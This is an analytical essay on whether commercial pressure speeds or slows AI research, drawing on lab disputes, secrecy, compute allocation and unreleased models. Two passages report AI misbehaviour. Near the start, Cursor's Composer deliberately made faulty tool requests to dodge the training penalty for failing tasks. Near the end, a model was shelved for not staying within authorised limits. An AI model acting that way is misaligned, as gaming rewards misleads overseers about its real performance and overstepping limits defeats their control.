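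Cursor's improvement to Tab is smaller than it sounds. If programmers gave both versions the same number of opportunities, the new one made 0.79 times as many suggestions and its acceptance rate was 1.28 times as high, so the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, but Tab did not write noticeably more of their code.

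Training on users can also expose problems worth studying. Cursor found that its model Composer sometimes made a deliberately faulty request to a software tool when it was likely to fail a task. The company had been leaving such cases out of its training data, so the model avoided the penalty for failing. Researchers already knew that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards, so this was only a new example, but a laboratory without users would have been less likely to find it.

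Laboratories clearly value users' conversations as training data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot to let it train on theirs, though it did not publish an estimate of the benefit. Business customers usually keep their data out of training, and both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude it by default. A laboratory could therefore double its revenue from large companies and gain hardly any more training data. It could also get a great deal of data from a free chatbot that loses money.

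## How commercial work can slow or narrow research

The pace of research would still depend on commercialisation if higher sales delayed discoveries instead of bringing them forward. This could happen in four ways. Product teams can take researchers and computing power away from exploratory work. Companies can keep their findings secret. They can also restrict the use of data and tools that other researchers need. Researchers can crowd into profitable topics and neglect better ideas.

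Commercialisation can both help and harm research. For example, a professor who leaves a university for a company stops training doctoral students but may get a thousand times more computing power. Evidence of harm is therefore not enough to show that research would be faster with less commercialisation.

### Staff and computing power

Sales can pay for more chips in the long run, but in any given month a company has a fixed number to divide between customers and experiments. In spring 2025, demand for ChatGPT's new image generator was so high that OpenAI borrowed computing power from research to keep the service running, Sam Altman later said.

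Suppose a company uses 70,000 of its 100,000 chips for research. If demand from customers doubles from 30,000 chips to 60,000, research keeps 40,000, 43 per cent fewer than before. With the elasticity of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk use, research output falls by about 11 per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.5, by about 24 per cent. A year or two later, the company may have used the new customers' payments to buy more than 30,000 extra chips. A surge in sales could therefore slow research at first and speed it up afterwards.

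Managers also have to decide which research gets the remaining chips, and this has caused a dispute at OpenAI. Citing ten current and former employees, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT (republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior managers for computing credits, and several people said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the company's image and video generators also felt neglected. Those generators are products too, so OpenAI seems to have favoured work close to ChatGPT rather than commercial work in general.

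Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows, and people close to him said the company's leaders refused him the staff and computing power for this. Others said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising. If so, the disagreement was at least partly scientific. Even a laboratory with no customers would have to turn down some projects.

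Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. If research and training still made up the share of OpenAI's computing bill that Epoch AI estimated for 2024, long-term work would have to use more than 70 per cent of the computing for research and training to account for most of the company's total. That is possible if Chen counts most work on future language models as foundational, but his critics probably would not.

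Chen also said that deployment strengthens research by speeding up feedback and making the work more rigorous. Published results from training on users' data give this some support, but they mostly show better products rather than new methods.

Tom Cunningham, lead author of the feedback-loop model described earlier, was among those who reportedly left OpenAI over its change of direction. According to The Irish Times, he suggested the company was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted it. He worked in its economic research team, so his departure is weak evidence of how OpenAI searches for new AI methods.

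Google DeepMind had a similar dispute that summer. On 5 August 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. The chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over running the laboratory day to day. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left with three other well-known researchers to found a start-up.

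In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, a source said that senior leaders in Google Cloud, the company's main AI business, were pleased. The source expected Kavukcuoglu to make the Gemini models more product-oriented. A year earlier, some former colleagues of Hassabis had told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. The Week's *Google: An exodus of AI talent* (2026) summarised an article by Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, who also thought the changes showed a greater focus on commercialisation.

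Alphabet did not explain the changes, and other accounts make it seem less likely that commercial priorities won out over research. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that, according to two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, nobody had forced him out. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that a Google spokesperson told Fortune DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

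Both companies concentrated on their main products when rivals were overtaking them. Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates. Companies may therefore move researchers into product work more because they fear losing customers than because sales are high. A tax on all AI sales could weaken this pressure by reducing the profits available, or strengthen it by making companies compete for fewer customers.

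### Who is leaving, and for where

One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote its paper on AlphaFold2, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some moved to Gemini-related projects, but others stayed in scientific research, moving to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion.

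The staff figures in Nolan's article do not show a simple shift from science to products either. They come from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical employees through public information. Over twelve months, specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6 per cent of those who joined. Zeki calls this a net loss, and reports gains in robotics and in machine learning for science. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left. At that rate, for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 language-model specialists and hired about 31, so their number probably grew while their share fell.

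Many people who leave continue similar research elsewhere. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. These moves may hurt DeepMind without slowing the field, apart from the months teams lose while they rebuild.

Professors also train future researchers, so their moves to industry can affect more than their own research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that more than 200 AI professors at North American universities took jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018, including those who kept a part-time university post. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was clearest when the professor had tenure, taught at a leading university or worked on deep learning. Gofman and Jin think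 the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI.

This study measures the effect on start-ups, not on basic discoveries. But students who know less about AI are presumably also less likely to discover new methods, and that loss would appear only years later. A company that hires a professor benefits immediately and doesn't bear the later loss.

Universities struggle to match AI companies' pay. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 newsletter, that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Chad Jones, who proposed the equation for research that Cunningham and colleagues use, was among the economists who had recently left academic jobs for AI companies. These economists study AI's effects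 and do not build it, but their moves suggest that companies can now attract established academics from well outside computer science. Hashim thinks that access to unreleased systems may tempt them even more than money.

### Secrecy

If a company discovers a better way to train models and does not publish it, researchers elsewhere spend time and computing power finding it again, or keep improving an older method that the company already knows is worse. Secrecy can therefore slow the field without slowing the company, which can still use its own discovery. But if its rivals are also secretive, the company cannot use their discoveries.

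The delays add up when discoveries build on one another. Suppose five discoveries each take a year, and each depends on the one before. If researchers publish immediately, the whole series takes five years. If a different company makes each discovery and waits six months before publishing, the four waits between discoveries add two years. A single company that made all five would still need only five years.

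Google DeepMind made its internal review stricter and imposed a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Researchers found it especially hard to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that the new rules would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

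Other developers leave out the details. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, training data and training method, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

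Paper counts also suggest that companies publish a smaller share of AI research than they once did. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020.

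Industry's share can fall even when companies publish more, so these falls do not necessarily mean that companies are hiding more. If companies began with 30 per cent of all papers and everyone else's output then doubled, companies could publish 62 per cent more papers and their share would still fall by 14 per cent. Industry's share also began to fall before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the race to sell chatbots cannot have started the decline.

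The content of the papers may also have changed. Companies' recent papers give more of the information needed to repeat the experiments, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that this may be because the code and data no longer offer a competitive advantage. If so, a count of papers understates the loss, because companies withhold their most useful results.

Reasoning models give a rough idea of how long a company's training method stays secret. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek published a method with similar results in January 2025, about four months after o1's release. Journalists had reported on OpenAI's project as early as November 2023, so outsiders may have waited more than a year. Releasing o1 probably shortened the wait by showing other researchers that the approach worked.

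Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, though companies try to delay this. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind used noncompete agreements to keep some departing employees in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year. During that time neither DeepMind nor the new employer benefits from their research. California, where many of the other laboratories are, does not enforce such agreements.

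### Restrictions on data and tools

The best evidence that ownership can slow research comes from the human genome. In 1998 the company Celera began trying to sequence the genome before a publicly funded project did. It published a draft in 2001, but its contracts required companies to pay for access and let academics consult the data free only if they agreed not to redistribute or commercialise it. The public project sequenced the same genes again and released them without restrictions, so Celera had lost control of all of them by 2003.

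Heidi Williams used this episode as a natural experiment in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). She compared genes Celera sequenced first with genes the public project released in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of about 1.2 papers on each Celera gene's links to human traits and diseases, and 2.1 on each public gene's. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with over 5 per cent of the public genes.

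Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also took account of other differences between the genes and tracked what happened when the public project released them. She concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because scientists had already built up knowledge of the public genes and kept working on them.

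Like the comparisons between diseases, these figures do not measure the effect on the whole field, because scientists who avoided a Celera gene may have studied a public one instead. Celera may have sped up genetics overall, because the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 a few months after the company began competing with it. Having the complete genome two years earlier could easily have outweighed a temporary loss of research on some 1,700 genes.

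Patents seem to do less harm than Celera's contracts did. In *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (2007), Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied 340 articles from the journal *Nature Biotechnology*. The American patent office later granted patents on the findings in 169 of them, typically about three years after publication. Murray and Stern compared citations of these articles before and after the grant with citations of similar articles that had no patent. After the grant, citations were 10 to 20 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been.

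Fewer citations do not necessarily mean fewer discoveries, since some researchers may have switched to an equally good method that nobody owned. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and found that patents had no important effect on later research. A patent application makes a finding public, whereas Celera limited access to the data itself, which may explain why its restrictions did more damage.

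AI companies control access in a way closer to Celera's contracts. A researcher who pays to use a closed model can see its answers but not the numbers inside it, and the leading companies' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build competing models. Researchers can use open models instead, as geneticists could use the public genome, but this helps less if the open models are weaker.

Access to AI systems will matter more if they become important research tools. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, reports interviews on this subject. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research private, and a fifth expected a public release. Some thought that keeping the models private could speed up the companies' own research. Others expected commercial pressure to push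 such models onto the market, which would widen access.

### Crowding into profitable topics

A company has good reason to prefer research that will soon improve its products, even if another line of work would be more valuable in the long run. When several companies compete for the same goal, each has even less reason to explore an alternative. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, illustrate the risk with nuclear power, where military demand led the industry to settle on the light-water reactor, although other designs might have suited civilian power stations better.

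To check whether AI research was narrowing, researchers used a statistical model to sort about 110,000 AI papers, posted online up to August 2020, into topics based on their summaries. They then measured how evenly the papers were spread across those topics. Diversity had stopped growing in the years before the study and may have declined. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than academic ones, mainly because a few large technology companies published so many of them. These companies concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on older methods, health or the social effects of AI.

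Diversity can fall in a growing field even while every topic gains researchers. If alternatives to deep learning fell from half of all papers to a fifth while the total grew tenfold, there would still be four times as many papers on the alternatives. Companies are also not the only cause of the narrowing. Klinger and colleagues find that smaller universities and research groups do much to keep academic research diverse, and suggest that they have less reason to join races. American academics had long preferred hand-written rules, mostly before there was a market for expert systems.

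More recent work finds a similar pattern. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, reports that AI research concentrates on a limited set of tasks and methods, especially when companies take part. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another, and that they cite newer work than other AI papers do. Researchers in any fast-moving subject would cite recent work, so the newer citations are only weak evidence of a commercial bias.

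Companies' influence on what others study may matter more than the number of papers they write. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured this influence in a 2023 paper in *Science*, and Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises their results. The table adds a figure calculated from *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

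| Measure | Industry's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New PhDs in AI who take jobs in industry | About 70 per cent, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier | Eastwood |
| Largest AI models of each year | 96 per cent | Eastwood |
| Leading benchmark models | 91 per cent | Eastwood |
| Papers on foundation models | About 22 per cent | *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* |

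Academics write most of the papers on foundation models, but companies build nearly all the largest models. In 2021 industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide, while the American government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to it. Most of industry's spending was not for basic research, so the gap in research funding is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large enough that academics often have to study models that companies designed. This gives companies a lot of control over the research agenda. Nur Ahmed told Eastwood that when companies set the benchmarks, academic researchers are more likely to follow their lead than to try something different.

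François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning, said in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn new tasks as well as people can) by five to ten years. He said this was because OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their best work, and because excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas.

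Chollet did not explain his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, and later events make it less plausible. Six months after the interview, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent on his test, where GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. OpenAI had built o3 from a language model, so the popular approach was not a dead end. Chollet could fairly answer that o3 needed a new training method, not just a larger model, but researchers had found that method while working on language models. Nobody knows whether the neglected ideas would have done better.

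### The decline of science in large companies

Companies can also respond to commercial pressure by doing less science of any kind. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi documented this in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), a study of large American companies from 1980 to 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less over the period. Investors also came to place less value on a company's scientific research, while the value they placed on its patents held steady.

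Arora and colleagues found little sign of a change in publishing habits that could explain the fall in papers. Inventors were also still using science. The decline seemed to be associated with foreign competition and with companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. The second link fits Nelson's argument that a company with many products has a better chance of using an unexpected discovery.

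Much of this need not have slowed discovery, because universities could do the science and companies could buy the results or hire the researchers. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, told Eastwood that the pharmaceutical industry works roughly this way. Universities can afford to look for new drug targets, and companies pay for clinical trials. He doubts that AI research can be divided so neatly, because a new capability often has to be built into an entire large model that universities can neither afford nor obtain.

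In the 2010s, AI companies mostly did the opposite of the companies in Arora's study, hiring scientists and publishing widely. That makes the recent disputes at OpenAI and DeepMind more important. If these laboratories cut back exploratory work, as AT&T and IBM eventually did, universities would find it harder to take it over than they did in other industries.

### When concentration helps

Thompson thinks companies' dominance has benefits as well as drawbacks, and points out that it brings cheaper and better products. It has also given academics better tools. Google and Meta developed TensorFlow and PyTorch, the software that most researchers have used to build neural networks, and released both for free. Shared tools are more useful when everyone works on similar methods, because one group's improvement to the training of transformers can help thousands of others the next day.

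Concentrating researchers on one approach can therefore speed up discovery when that approach is much more productive than the rest. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, and each approach yields discoveries in proportion to the square root of the number of people working on it. This is the Jones equation with λ equal to 0.5, ignoring any change in how hard ideas are to find. Suppose also that one approach yields three times as many discoveries as the other with the same number of people.

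| Researchers on the better approach | Researchers on the other approach | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 28.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 31.6 |

Putting everyone on the better approach produces more than splitting them evenly between the two, so a field can be too diverse. But moving ten of those people to the weaker approach increases total output, because they duplicate less of each other's work there. If the two approaches were equally productive, an even split would produce 41 per cent more than putting everyone on one.

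Nobody knows in advance which approach will stay productive, and researchers cannot always revive a neglected one quickly. The field's crowding into deep learning after 2012 was close to the favourable case in the table. The same crowding would have been harmful in 1985, when most of the money was going into expert systems.

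## Research without products or public release

A few laboratories now operate without products, which could keep product work from drawing researchers away from exploratory projects. Investors have given these laboratories billions of dollars. Larger companies have also used powerful models for research while keeping them off general sale. These arrangements come closer than any others in AI to separating research from sales, but all of them still get money or equipment from commercial AI.

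### Laboratories with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. SSI said it would release no product until it had developed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly all fields. The company had about 20 employees in early 2025, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

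SSI has raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake for an undisclosed sum. SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

SSI had published no research by August 2026, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), so outsiders cannot say what it has discovered. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia got "rare access" to the company's secret work before investing. But the investment is weak evidence that the work is good, since Nvidia also gained a customer for its chips. An investor said in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month, but it does not appear to have done so.

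SSI avoids customers but relies heavily on the market for AI equipment. It first trained its systems on Google's TPUs through the cloud service of Alphabet, one of its investors. It is now getting access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform.

Yann LeCun, whose group built LeNet, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and now leads research at AMI Labs. The lab has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. AMI is trying to build *world models*, which predict how physical surroundings will change. A co-founder said in September 2026 that AMI was still researching and building, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a summary of a TechCrunch report in the Saudi newspaper عكاظ. The co-founder gave no product plans or dates.

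AMI's main method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA network is given part of an image or video and predicts an abstract summary of the rest, rather than every pixel. A model trained on traffic video can then learn where a car is going without predicting how each leaf on a tree will move. In late May, researchers close to LeCun published preprints that gave mathematical support for this approach but showed that current models remain brittle.

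LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, while he worked at Meta. In 2025 Meta's researchers trained a version on more than a million hours of internet video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it to plan a robot arm's movements. Meta's advertising revenue paid for that work, so AMI began with an idea that a very commercial company had already supported for years. AMI has been working for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge whether it can develop JEPA faster without products.

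Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to found the start-up Discovery Loop in August 2026. Its founders want AI to propose hypotheses, design experiments, analyse the results and repeat the process thousands of times. They plan to improve their own models this way first, then move on to medicines, biology, chips and materials. Infobae's *Google apoyará a 4 ex trabajadores con dinero* (2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will provide cloud computing for the first year.

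On 2 December Discovery Loop announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. That is about $28 million for each of its 43 staff, so most of the money is presumably for computing. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, but that number does not show whether any found something new. It has begun to share early results with a few companies, which may become its customers.

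An independent laboratory may later join a larger company. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet co-founded in 2024, also works on world models but already has a product, Marble. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it would join the chip company AMD, partly to expand its work and get closer to the hardware.

### DeepSeek's hedge fund

DeepSeek in its early years is a better example of research that did not depend on AI sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to choose its trades. The fund had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its research. In a 2024 interview, Liang said he had no near-term plans to raise outside money, and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

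DeepSeek published its methods, and other developers have adopted several of them. When a transformer writes text, it keeps data about every earlier word in memory to avoid repeating calculations. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced a way to compress these data, and reported that its new model needed 93 per cent less memory for them than its previous one. Earlier that year it had published a way to train models by trial and error that uses less computing power. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training rewards the ones that score above the group's average. The method does not need a second large network to estimate how well the model should have done. DeepSeek later used it for R1-Zero.

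DeepSeek still owed a lot to commercial AI. Its chips came from Nvidia, and the design of its first general language model largely followed Meta's Llama. It also sold access to its models from 2024, though at very low prices. High-Flyer's profits came partly from using AI to trade. But the fund sold investment returns rather than AI, so a slump in chatbot sales would not have directly reduced DeepSeek's budget.

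A similar patron probably could not pay for frontier research now. DeepSeek estimated that the main training run for V3, its December 2024 model, would have cost about $5.6 million at GPU rental prices, excluding earlier experiments. A successful hedge fund could clearly afford such runs, but few could spend the $7 billion that SSI has raised.

### How expected sales affect a company with none

SSI's investors own shares, which will be valuable only if the company eventually earns money or someone buys it in the hope that it will. Suppose an investor thinks SSI will be worth $1 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Exame puts its valuation at about $32 billion. At that price, ignoring the long wait for a return, the investment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 3.2 per cent.

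Now suppose a new law halved the profits from selling superintelligence. Success would be worth only $500 billion, so buying shares would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 6.4 per cent. An investor who put the chance at 5 per cent would buy before the law and refuse afterwards, although SSI had no sales in either case. SSI's research would therefore depend on the prospect of commercialisation even if it never sold anything.

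The effect might take years to appear, because SSI can fund its research with money it has already raised. This makes SSI largely independent of current sales, but not entirely, because two of its investors, Nvidia and Alphabet, earn money from today's AI customers.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its charter includes a public purpose, and some of the more than 200 individuals who invested in it may care more about science than profit. But its largest backers include venture capital funds, which have to earn a return for their own investors.

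### Models for research but not for general sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws first. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and set a price for use beyond that, so the restricted release was still partly commercial.

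Anthropic also used the model for its own research. Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography with Mythos Preview, using $100,000 worth of tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for AI). Anthropic could therefore make discoveries with a model that most customers could not buy. But the money to train and run the model still came from a company with large sales and investors who expected those sales to grow.

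OpenAI has repeatedly used unreleased models for mathematics. In February 2026 it tried one on ten research problems (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In May it announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (OpenAI, 2026). Around the start of August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun to release Astra by early September, when Axios reported on the results in *AI is changing math* (2026).

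That wait was only about a month, so it shows that research can come before release but not that research can continue indefinitely without release. OpenAI also chose which successes to announce. Willison points out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

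If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the computing time per success rises from three hours to about 32 (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372), which would still be very little computing for a new theorem.

### What remains unverified

Many of these results may turn out to be wrong. By late November, OpenAI had translated the proofs of about 42 per cent of the main results into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious.

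OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

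A Lean proof can still leave doubts. In September OpenAI said its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues, who found that the Lean code does not match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

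Outsiders know even less about a later claim. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has not published the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

Even if every proof is right, the manuscripts mostly report discoveries made by AI, not basic discoveries about how to build AI. The method that made the model so good at mathematics would be a basic discovery if it has general use, but OpenAI has not published it. The manuscripts show how well an unreleased model can do research in one field where answers are relatively easy to check. Any conclusion drawn from this about AI research is an inference, since AI research needs experiments and has no equivalent of Lean.

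OpenAI gave away 722 AI-generated maths manuscripts, but they may still help it commercially. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that such results could make the company look closer to human-level AI before its planned stock-market launch. OpenAI also intends to release the model that produced the manuscripts but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

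### Withholding a model and pausing work on it

A company that withholds a model gives up sales but can continue to use and train it. On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the network produced by the first and largest stage of training, for further training, so most of the computing used for GPT-6.1 was probably not wasted.

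Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is plausible but unconfirmed that Astra used the same base model as GPT-6.1. If it did, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed a product without discarding the work behind it.

OpenAI also paused some training in August and September. The September pause covered training, evaluation and internal use of the company's most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the table, reinforcement learning means training by trial and error.

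| Measure | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, from April | General sale | Anthropic's own use, and use by selected organisations |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | The public release planned for October | Reportedly, further training of the base model |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
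| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

The September pause limited research more directly than either decision to withhold a model did, because OpenAI's researchers could not use their best systems even internally. Customers could presumably still use its existing products, so the company kept making sales while some of its most advanced research stopped. But the pause lasted 11 days, or 3 per cent of a year, which is too short to show up in any measure of discovery.

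The manuscripts cannot settle the question either. OpenAI published them five days after work resumed, but the file name of one it withdrew includes the date 18 September, which was before the pause. The model may have written many of the others before the pause too.

### What a limit on release would do to research

If a government banned all companies from releasing any model more capable than those already on sale, but let them train and use new ones internally, the immediate effect on research would probably be small. Anthropic's work on cryptography and OpenAI's on mathematics are direct evidence that a company can do research with a model it does not sell to the public.

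Research might speed up at first, because a company would not need chips to serve customers of the new model. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 for research, 25,000 for existing products and 15,000 reserved for the next release. If the law forbids that release and the company gives the reserved chips to its researchers, they have 25 per cent more computing power. If the elasticity of research output with respect to computing power is 0.5, their output rises by about 12 per cent. Nobody has observed this after a release limit, but OpenAI has moved chips from research to a popular product that needed them.

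The lost revenue would slow research later. Suppose the company had planned to double its chips to 200,000 within a year, with 120,000 for research. Without income from the new model, it can afford only 150,000. If existing products need 50,000, researchers get 100,000, 17 per cent fewer than planned. Their output is then about 9 per cent lower than it would have been. These numbers are invented, and the fall in revenue is an inference. No large AI company has yet kept all its new models off the market long enough to test it.

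The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for existing models because no company could offer anything better. When one company withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its customers can instead pay a competitor that also does research. An industry-wide limit would not give customers this reason to switch, but it would probably slow the growth of total revenue.

Investors' reaction is harder to predict. They might wait if they expected the limit to last two years, but if they expected it to be permanent, they would have much less reason to fund new models. The SSI example with the halved profits would then apply to the whole industry.

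A release limit would also prevent companies from learning how ordinary users react to their newest models. Companies have published evidence that such data improve products, but any effect on basic discovery is an inference. Researchers at universities and rival companies would lose access to new models and the hints they get from releases like o1, so the field might lose more than the company that has to keep its model private.

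Companies could avoid some of these losses by selling what a model produces instead of access to the model. High-Flyer did this when it used machine learning to earn money in financial markets, and Discovery Loop's plans for medicines and chips could lead to a similar business. If a private model designed a valuable drug, its owner could sell the drug and spend the profits on research. A limit on releasing models would then reduce revenue much less than a limit on commercial use.
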